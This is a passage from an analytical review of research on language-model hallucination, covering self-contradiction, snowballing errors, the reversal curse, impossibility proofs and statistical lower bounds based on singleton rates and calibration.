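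Tests that compare what models produce with how they judge it used more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models generate something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property, across 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When it had to confirm its own examples of a concept, it scored 0.86. Each score comes from few trials, but the difference between the two tasks is too large for the small sample to explain.

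### Defending an early error

Contradictions within one answer have another cause. What a model writes becomes part of the input for the next token, so after a false statement, text that supports it is a likely continuation.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions that a model should not be able to answer in a single step. One set asked whether certain numbers were prime. Both models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" anyway, and GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time. It then had to justify the answer it had given. In one case, it wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Asked in a new chat, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when shown them separately, and ChatGPT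 rejected 67%.

A model with a habit of saying "no" would also pass that check. But in two of the three sets the original mistake was a wrong "yes", so such a habit can't fully explain the result. GPT-4 seems to have had the knowledge it needed to avoid many of these falsehoods.

Changing the amount of randomness made little difference, but when the models were asked to reason step by step before answering, errors disappeared on one set and fell to 30% or less on the others. Today's reasoning models do this by default, and researchers disagree about how far it protects them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that making models larger does not help. With reasoning turned on, however, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable up to the hundredth turn, even when every earlier answer in the conversation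 was wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks, but did worse on a test of logic.

But *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models failed attempts at a problem and found that their new attempts had similar errors, even when the prompt said the draft was wrong. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), when seven open-weight models chose wrong answers on a hard science test, more than 75% of those answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. These results may be compatible. Fresh reasoning could well protect a model from wrong answers to earlier steps, but less so from a bad argument about the problem it is trying to solve.

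Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in longer factual texts. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and this ratio grew with model size. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but that doesn't follow, because the largest model made fewer unsupported claims than the smallest in both situations. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying by the ratios, the chance after an unsupported claim fell from about 80% to 50%. The ratio grew because the first chance fell faster than the second.

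### Facts learned in one direction

To test reversal, Berglund and colleagues needed facts that the model could not have seen in training. They trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but 0% of the time when they put the name first. In the name-first case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, since all of them kept the same order.

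When asked about real celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of them, but given the parent, it could name the child in only 33% of the resulting pairs. This comparison is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, and because the pairs included only celebrities whose parent GPT-4 had already named. Still, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same imbalance.

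GPT-4 easily reverses a fact that is in its prompt. So the failure is in how models learn facts, not in their ability to reason about them, which fits the view that current models stay too close to the patterns in their training data. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, showing that the weights needed to answer the reverse question stay at zero when the model is trained only on the forward relation.

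The curse isn't a limit on all language models, though. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversal by training on each text backwards as well as forwards, while keeping names intact. They also explain that more data alone won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even a very large corpus may contain them in only one order.

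These remedies may be shallower than they look. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined the internal representations of models that had learned to answer in both directions by training on text with masked words. The forward and reverse versions of a fact lay far apart, which suggests that the models had stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate facts.

### Unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar questions

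The few relevant studies don't show that models contradict themselves more on obscure subjects, which they should if contradiction came from the same gaps as fabrication. Mündler and colleagues chose subjects ranging from famous to little known and found contradictions throughout. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no more consistent across rewordings of sentences from their training data than across rewordings of sentences they had not seen.

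A model may even check an added premise less carefully when it recognises the problem. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) planted contradictions in 177 olympiad problems that Qwen3.5-4B had previously solved twice, and compared how often the model noticed them in more and less familiar problems. The results support this idea, but they come from one small model.

Whether the form of the question is familiar seems to matter more. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son concerns one of the most famous actors in the world, but few documents present the relationship in that order. Language has a similar effect. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) put the same multiple-choice questions to models in twelve languages. Qwen-2.5-7B got 54% right in the nine languages with the most training text and 42% right in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It got only 5.3% of the facts right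 in all twelve. If its answers in different languages were unrelated, that figure would be about 0.03%, so the model evidently shares some knowledge across languages. But a fact that it can state in one language is clearly not always available to it in the others.

Distribution shift therefore seems to affect the two faults differently. Fabrication gets worse when the subject is new to the model, while contradiction can appear even when the subject is familiar and only the wording, order or language is new.

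### One fault or two

Surveys such as that of Lamba and colleagues reasonably classify both contradiction and fabrication as hallucination, since one side of any contradiction must be false. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) also proposes a common mechanism, in which models learn associations between sequences of words. These associations run in one direction, which would explain the reversal curse, and a false premise strengthens the wrong ones, which would explain snowballing. This may well be true, but the mechanism is too general to show whether a remedy for one fault would also cure the other.

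There is good evidence that self-contradiction and fabrication can each occur without the other's usual cause. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeats in all 15 random samples. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, did no better than chance at separating consistent errors from correct answers. The two-sample filter that Kalai and colleagues tested should also miss these errors, because the samples agree.

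Copying popular misconceptions from the web seems to explain only a small part of models' consistent errors. Different models should share errors copied this way, but of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. This doesn't rule out a larger role for copying, because Llama3.1-70B is much larger and may have answered more of these questions correctly.

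In the opposite case, a model has the right answer but fails to give it reliably, as GPT-4 did with the prime numbers. Faghih and colleagues argue that this is common, since models that fail a question often answer at least one rewording of it correctly. I would discount this a little if it were the only evidence, because a model that guesses several times will sometimes be right by luck.

Mündler and colleagues found that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, as one would expect from two guesses. In the rest, one sentence was true.

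If contradiction and fabrication were the same fault, abstention should cure both. A model that declines every question is consistent, and Llama-3.1 8B, which declined about 95% of the SimpleQA questions, had mixed grades on only 4%. But partial abstention doesn't restore consistency, because whether a model abstains also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-4o declined about half of the questions and still had mixed grades on 34%.

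Faghih and colleagues also had models reword a question before answering it. They report that this improved performance for six of seven models. The share of correct answers did rise, but the share of wrong answers also rose in six of the seven. GPT-3.5 went from 9% right and 40% wrong to 12% right and 68% wrong, because it said "I don't know" less often. A user who wants to avoid false statements would be better off without this method.

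Greater consistency does not necessarily make a model safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency scores with how often it repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after allowing for medical knowledge. The result is tentative because it rests on only ten models, and within any one model, consistency did not predict which topics it would get wrong. A model that approves of whatever it sees would also score well on many of the consistency tests, as the researchers acknowledge, but it would be a poor choice for a clinic because it would approve its own incomplete advice.

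### Training models to agree

If the trouble is that training scores each answer separately, an obvious remedy is to score answers together. Pres and colleagues propose adding a term to the usual objective:

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here L measures how well the model does on individual examples, φ is higher when the answers to two related questions agree, and λ sets how much agreement counts. The first term is essential because a model could satisfy the second by giving the same answer to every rewording of a question, even if that answer is wrong.

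Researchers can easily mistake a gain in accuracy for a gain in consistency, or reward a model for being wrong in every language. To address this, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims that a model gets right in English and counts how many it still gets right in translation. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares methods separately on pairs of answers where both are right, both are wrong, or only one is right.

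Von Rad and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether such training carries over to new inputs. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their multilingual questions using four methods, then tested them on other benchmarks. DCO, which directly aligns a model's answers across languages, gave the largest gains in consistency on questions like those in training. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the share of facts the model got right in all twelve languages from 5.3% to 11.8%. A broader score of agreement between languages rose by 5.9 points on both models, but by only 0.2 and 0.5 points on a different set of facts. When Qwen had to write its own answers instead of choosing from a list, DCO barely improved its accuracy.

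The researchers' own method rewards correct answers, with a bonus for being correct in every language. It added less consistency on the familiar questions, but it raised Qwen's accuracy on written answers by 9.4 points in languages from the training set and by 8.2 points in ten languages outside it. Some of the improvement therefore extended to new inputs, but it was mostly in recalling facts, and on the different set of facts the method slightly reduced agreement between languages.

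Results on reworded questions have been more encouraging. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained models that look up documents to give similar answers to paraphrases of a question. The models also became more consistent on a dataset not used in training, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The paper concedes that the method sometimes produces answers that are consistent but wrong, and argues that this is still better than being inconsistent and wrong. But consistent errors are no better for a user who asks once and never checks, and they are worse for anyone who compares answers to detect errors, because the wrong answers now agree.

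## The view that no computable model can avoid hallucination

If hallucination results from a limit on computation itself, no training method can remove it entirely, whether the method rewards accuracy or consistency. This is the broadest sense of "fundamental", and *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the best-known argument for it.

### A world with one right answer per input

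Truth in the real world is hard to define mathematically, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified "formal world". It consists of every possible text input s and a ground truth function f, where f(s) is "the only correct output" for s. If s is "What is the sum of binary numbers 10 and 11?", then f(s) is "101".

They treat a language model as a total computable function, meaning a program that takes any text and returns another text after finitely many steps. Nothing about neural networks enters the argument. Training gives the model correct pairs of s and f(s) one at a time, and each pair puts it in a new state: h₀ before training, h₁ after one example, and so on. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every one of its states gets at least one input wrong:

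for every i there is an s such that hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s)

In some ways this setup is easier than real training. The examples contain no errors and never run out, and the model can make any number of mistakes as long as it eventually reaches a state in which it makes none. Xu and colleagues reason that if even this model must fail, real ones must fail too.

### The diagonal proof

The proof borrows a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Start with any list of models that a computer can generate. Each model has many training states, so put all the states of all the models on a single list, and put all possible inputs on another. Then make a table of what each state outputs for each input. Here is a corner of such a table, with just one state per model:

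| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **4** | 7 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 4 | **6** |
| Truth function f | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The function f defines the correct answer to each input by changing the diagonal entry (in bold), here by adding one. Model 0 is therefore wrong on input 0, model 1 on input 1 and model 2 on input 2. Model 1 happens to be right on input 2, but it is still wrong on input 1. Continuing down the infinite table gives every state at least one wrong answer. The function f is also computable, since anyone can find the correct answer to input i by running state i on it and changing the output.

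Theorem 1 states this result for any list of models that a computer can generate. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues say this list includes all current LLMs.

Theorem 2 extends the errors to infinitely many inputs. The correct answer to input i must now differ from the outputs of states 0 to i on that input. In the table, the answer to input 2 must avoid 6, 7 and 6, so it could be 8. State 0 is then wrong on every input, and state 100 is wrong on every input from input 100 onwards.

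Theorem 3 covers every computable model, however slow. No computer can generate a complete list of the programs that always finish, so this method can't produce one computable truth function f on which every model hallucinates. Instead, the proof builds a separate truth function for each model. A model therefore can't eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its work, for example through chain of thought.

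### A truth built to defeat the model

Suppose the three inputs in the table were "1 + 1", "2 + 2" and "3 + 3". Model 0's arithmetic would be perfect, but it would count as hallucinating because the constructed truth is 3, 5 and 7. The proof shows only that each model fails in some possible world, which may not be ours. Bowen Xu (2025) makes the same objection in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, using the example of a tester who asks for 1 + 1 and changes the right answer after every reply.

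The best defence of this view is that computable models also cannot determine some ordinary truths. Xu and colleagues give the example of deciding whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, points out that this kind of limit goes back to Church and Turing in the 1930s. A program that must answer yes or no to every such question will get some of them wrong.

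But few users ask such questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain hallucinations on problems that a model can compute. Most of the fabrications described so far involve such problems, since recalling a birthday or the meaning of PGGB takes hardly any computation.

They also prove that, for any list of truth functions a computer can generate, some model can learn every function on the list from finitely many examples and no longer hallucinate. One way is to go through the list and keep the first function that fits all the examples so far. If the truth about the world were on such a list, the diagonal argument would not rule out a model free of hallucination, but nobody knows whether it is.

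The paper's experiments add little support for this view. They asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to list every string of a given length made from given letters. The list grows exponentially with the length, so a model with limited running time must eventually fail. With the letters a and b, all five models had failed by length seven, where the list has only 128 strings. But GPT-4 Turbo correctly listed all 243 five-letter strings of a, b and c, a longer list, and failed the same task with x, y and z. Limited running time can't explain these results, though dependence on familiar patterns might.

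### Any procedure that gives answers

Because the proof doesn't depend on how a model works, it also applies to a chess program, to an encyclopedia with an index and, if human thought is computable, to a person. It therefore can't explain why one system hallucinates more than another, such as why GPT-5.5 hallucinates more than Gemini 4 Argon on obscure facts.

Xu and colleagues themselves describe computational limits as one of many causes of hallucination. They also say that Theorem 3 does not apply when a model receives information about f from outside its training examples, for instance from a search engine or a database. The theorem therefore limits a model used alone, but may not limit a larger system that includes such sources.

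### Whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination

Under the 2024 definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever it isn't the one correct output. A model that always answered "I don't know" would still hallucinate, because the proof would construct a truth function with a different correct answer.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) relaxes the definition by allowing several correct answers per input, and extends the proof to models that assign probabilities to outputs. This answers the objection that most questions have more than one good answer, but a model still can't avoid hallucination by abstaining. The proof requires the set of correct answers to exclude the model's most probable output, even if that output is "I don't know". In the paper's example, a model is asked for a grammatical sentence it is incapable of generating, and a refusal counts as failing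 the task, although "I can't do that" would be an honest answer by everyday standards.

Xu and colleagues reply to this objection. They agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and limit their claim to "useful" models, which eventually answer a question outside their training data. Once a model does so, there is some formal world in which its answer is wrong. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim, because it applies to any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, however well supported.

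Imamura's version is more convincing because it counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. A program can always abstain safely, so the result concerns how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements are neither provable nor refutable. Imamura shows that no program can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and also always stop with some reply to the rest, even if that reply can be "I abstain".

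A program could search for a proof and a refutation side by side, and it would find whichever exists. If neither exists, it would search forever, because it has no reliable way to determine when to stop. If it always stops eventually and is never wrong, it must abstain on some questions that have an answer.

In this setting, "fundamental" means that a perfectly reliable model must leave some questions unanswered, not that a model has to say anything false. Imamura describes the result as a worst-case theorem that doesn't estimate real error rates. The limit also doesn't apply in simpler areas of mathematics, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

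### A trade-off inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, also derives a trade-off, but from the way a model combines what its parts know. The paper treats those parts, such as attention heads (components that pick out relevant earlier text), as bidders in an auction. Ideally, the auction would have four properties:

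- Truthfulness: each part does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others do.
- Information conservation: the credits and charges to the parts for their contributions add up to zero.
- Participation: no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

The main theorem assumes that the parts have independent private knowledge and that the value each part assigns to an answer changes smoothly with that knowledge. Under these assumptions, the four properties can't all hold when the knowledge is "contested", roughly meaning that all the parts share some relevant fact.

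A result from auction theory fixes what a truthful and optimal auction must pay each part, except for an adjustment that can't depend on that part's own report. Suppose two parts hold the same fact, and their adjustments must total 0 if neither reports it and 1 if either or both do. A report from either part alone must then raise the total by 1. Because each part's report can affect only the other part's adjustment, the two increases add up to 2 when both report. The total must be 1, so no choice of adjustments meets the requirement.

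This argument is sound, but it concerns confidence beyond what the parts supplied, and Karpowicz acknowledges that an answer given with such confidence may still be correct. The proof never uses the participation property. The conflict disappears if honesty only has to be advantageous on average, or if some available answer expresses the whole relevant truth.

A second theorem covers parts that output probabilities. If two parts assign the next token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5. The usual penalty for a prediction, −log p, is 0.69 for that average, while the two separate penalties average 1.20. Karpowicz counts this gap as excess confidence, but it is the same whether the token makes the sentence true or false. In a third theorem, about transformers (the standard LLM design), redrawing the boundaries between the parts changes the size of the gap without changing the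 output.

Karpowicz's own example suggests how a model could avoid hallucinating. If a user asks about the outcome of trade talks and the model has information only that they took place, its reply could state that they took place and that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz calls this reply truthful and objects mainly that users may find it irritating, which a developer could reasonably accept.

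### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A model can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in use. Xu and colleagues offer Theorem 2 as an answer to the suggestion that a model's errors might be negligible, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly concludes from infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets only the questions after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's statistical lower bound, the diagonal argument doesn't give an error rate.

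Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this point into a theorem. They first strengthen the negative result, showing that a single truth function, which need not be computable, can defeat every computable model on infinitely many inputs. They then define the hallucination probability of a model h as

Pr(h(S) ∉ F(S))

where S is a random input and F(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it. They prove that a suitable training method can, with high probability, make this number as small as one likes, whatever the truth is. Both results hold at once, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability.

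The positive result holds only if the training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use, all the training answers are acceptable, and there is enough data. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires a limit on how often long inputs occur.

The proof uses an algorithm called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, unseen questions become rare, but the amount needed can be impractically large. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings of letters and spaces, while training corpora contain trillions of tokens.

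Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions about language. For any method and any fixed amount of data, there is some set of correct answers and some mix of inputs for which the model is wrong at least half the time on average. They don't present this as a prediction about real models, since real language has structure that a model can exploit. Their theorem that hallucinations can be made negligible is a good reply to anyone who blames everyday hallucinations on the diagonal argument, but it is not evidence that real models can reach a negligible rate with realistic data.

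Distribution shift removes the first condition, and Suzuki and colleagues explicitly exclude that case. Part of the guarantee still holds under a mild shift. If no input becomes more than ten times as common in use as it was in training, the hallucination probability can rise at most tenfold, say from 0.1% to 1%. But there is no such limit for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training, such as questions about later events or a new software package. If these make up 5% of use and the model gets them all wrong, its overall hallucination rate will be at least 5%, however good its training was. Even perfectly memorizing the answer given in training doesn't help if the right answer has since changed.

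The Rote Memorizer would at least return a blank when asked about the invented package. This avoids fabrication if a blank counts as abstention, but the Rote Memorizer can't answer any new question.

### The argument from an open world

Bowen Xu agrees that hallucinations can become rare in what the paper calls a closed world, where patterns in past data continue to hold. But the real world is open, with no fixed limits on space, time or the tasks that may arise. Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same hour every day, expects to be fed again on the day the farmer kills it. However much data a model is trained on, more than one pattern will fit it, and the model has no way to determine with certainty which will continue.

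The paper divides hallucinations into two types. False memorization contradicts something in the training data, and more training can correct it. False generalization goes beyond the training data and gets the answer wrong, and Bowen Xu considers this type inevitable. The classification doesn't count outdated facts as hallucinations, so it leaves out one of the clearest effects of distribution shift.

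Bowen Xu argues that models can't easily avoid hallucination by abstaining. A model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen the question. If it declined every question it hadn't seen, it would be little more than a database. Training a second model to detect errors doesn't solve the problem either, because the detector will also encounter cases unlike those it learned from.

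This argument bears more directly on distribution shift than the others do, and it's hard to deny that finite experience can't guarantee correct answers in an unlimited future. But without that guarantee, a model's error rate could still be high or low. Doctors and engineers have the same limit, and they are right often enough to be useful.

The argument also shows only that a model will reach some wrong conclusions, not that it must state them as fact. The turkey could expect its breakfast while admitting that its only evidence was past mornings. Similarly, a model that marked its guesses as guesses would sometimes be wrong without hallucinating in the everyday sense. To do that, it would have to detect when it was going beyond what it had learned. Bowen Xu's point about detectors gives good reason to think that no model will always detect this, but not that models will usually fail to.

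## The view that next-word prediction makes errors on rare facts unavoidable

Unlike the diagonal argument, the statistical argument relates how often a pretrained model makes false statements to a quantity one could in principle count in the training data. The errors are "fundamental" in the sense that they follow from fitting a model to text, no matter how clean the text is or how the network is designed. This does not imply that the finished assistant has to make them.

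### Facts without a pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People often write such posts, so a good predictor of text should give them a fair amount of probability. But if a model writes its own posts of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because only a tiny fraction of the possible lunches actually happened.

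Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, since no rule allows anyone to work them out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, do follow from a rule, and a model that has learned the rule has no statistical reason to get them wrong. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts. It assumes that each of n training documents contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. Then, with 99% probability:

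hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The monofact rate, later called the singleton rate, is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The last two terms are tiny if the corpus is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. So if half of all posts about lunch report a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes.

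Miscalibration here concerns whole statements, not tokens. It is measured by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then comparing those probabilities with how often the statements in each group occur. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were well calibrated on individual words. They hallucinated little, but only because their output was mostly incoherent.

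The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If only one unseen statement in a million is true, then nearly all the probability that a model gives to unseen statements must go to falsehoods. *Innovation* uses the same assumption to show that any model that makes statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data helps only if it leads the model to make fewer new statements.

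### Turing's estimate of what is missing

The model has trouble with facts that don't appear in its training data. Facts that appear once matter because a method devised by Alan Turing uses them to estimate how much the data has missed.

Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two strangers once each, in their obituaries. If we remove one mention, the other nine still contain that birthday unless it belongs to one of the strangers. Two of the ten mentions would therefore be new to someone who had seen only the other nine, so 20% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of somebody not yet in the corpus. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. An estimate from ten mentions is very rough, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of mentions, n, grows.

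The singleton rate counts mentions and not people. In this corpus half of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%.

### From writing statements to judging them

The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues reaches the same result by a more general route, which also covers errors other than rare facts. It starts from the observation that any language model can double as a judge. Choose a threshold, accept every statement to which the model gives a higher probability, and reject the rest. To test this judge, take half of the test items from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and pick the other half at random from all plausible errors. Theorem 1 then says:

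err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") when the threshold is 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid statements and plausible errors.
- δ is the calibration gap. Add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold, do the same with their probabilities in the training distribution, and take the difference.

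The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Above the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half of the test is divided equally among all |E| errors. The model writes each accepted error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice that error's share of the test.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the judge rejects. The training distribution gives statements below the threshold a total probability equal to twice these mistakes' share of the test. The model must give those statements the same total probability, to within δ. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability below the threshold goes to errors.

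In a small example, the bound nearly equals the model's actual error rate. Suppose the corpus omits somebody's birthday, the true date is the only valid answer, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

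Theorem 2 extends this to answers given in response to prompts. For each prompt c, let V_c be the valid responses and E_c the errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Neither theorem depends on the model writing one word at a time. Training a model to predict the next token is statistically the same as fitting it to whole documents. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to that fitting, and would expect the same errors from any other method of fitting a model to the distribution of text.

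### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution, but the model gives them a total probability of 70%. Multiplying each of their probabilities by a number slightly below one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would improve the model's predictions.

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to text x. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the absolute value of the slope of this loss as the multiplier starts to change. If δ isn't zero, adjusting the multiplier would still reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

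This is a good reason to expect a small gap, but it doesn't prove that any particular network has one. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 after pretraining support this expectation, although they concern a related kind of calibration on multiple-choice questions. An auditor with access to a model and its training data could check δ directly by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of the model's outputs above it.

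### A floor for birthdays

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's. Each training example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", which always counts as valid.

The supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes the "key trick" in the proof. Training gives the model no information about the birthdays that the corpus omits, so one can imagine picking those birthdays after training has finished. A judge that was fixed before the answers existed can't do better than chance on them. Its error rate on the test is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and doubling this, as Theorem 2 does, gives the missing mass itself. The singleton rate, sr, estimates the missing mass. With N training examples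 and a probability of at least 99%, the result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the floor is:

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 10⁸)/√10⁸ ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 ≈ 0.18

So the model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%" in their main text, leaving out the corrections. With a million examples the floor would be about 8%, and with 100,000 the formula gives no floor. The floor drops because the proof has to allow for an unlucky sample, and that allowance is larger when the sample is small, not because models trained on less data make fewer errors.

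The second half of the theorem gives a limit from above. Some calibrated model achieves, again with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

In the birthday case this is about 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is between 18% and 20.1%. The model in the proof memorises every birthday in the corpus. For anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as people do in the training distribution when that question comes up, and otherwise picks a date at random.

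This also explains why adding many examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not fully solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often people say they don't know the answer to a question, regardless of whether the model itself has the answer. If people who write about a little-known person's birthday nearly always know it, the model will nearly always supply a date.

The 20% is only an illustration. Finding the real figure would require counting the facts in a real corpus, which outsiders can rarely access. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why the figure may not be small. Developers remove duplicates from their training data, and in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

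### Errors from a poor model

If every fact of some kind appears several times in the corpus, the singleton rate is zero and Theorem 3 gives no positive lower bound on the error rate. This is consistent with models rarely getting the capitals of countries wrong. Publications should also have a low singleton rate, since authors list their work on websites and CVs and other people cite it. Yet fabricated citations were for years among the best-known hallucinations.

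Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault here. A network has to store book titles alongside everything else it has learned, and it does so less reliably than a database. Theorem 4 covers this cause for multiple-choice questions with C possible answers, exactly one of which is right:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

Here opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any judge built from that type of model can achieve. The theorem doesn't require calibration.

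A trigram model is the simplest example. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts from only the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it can't distinguish the right ending from the wrong one. With two choices and an opt(G) of 1/2, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 1/2. More data would not help, but a model that uses the whole sentence could easily choose the right ending.

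Letter counting is a modern example of such an error, since models receive tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1 could still count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, so this kind of error is "fundamental" only to one type of model.

Citations are a fair test of the theory. Kalai and Vempala argued in 2023 that there was no statistical reason for models to invent references, and that changes to pretraining might fix this. By 2026, Queen and Zou had found that the best models rarely invent references. The theory allowed for this improvement but didn't predict it.

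### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in *PNAS* in 2026, by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A 50% share at a singleton rate of 100% doesn't violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

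They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower.

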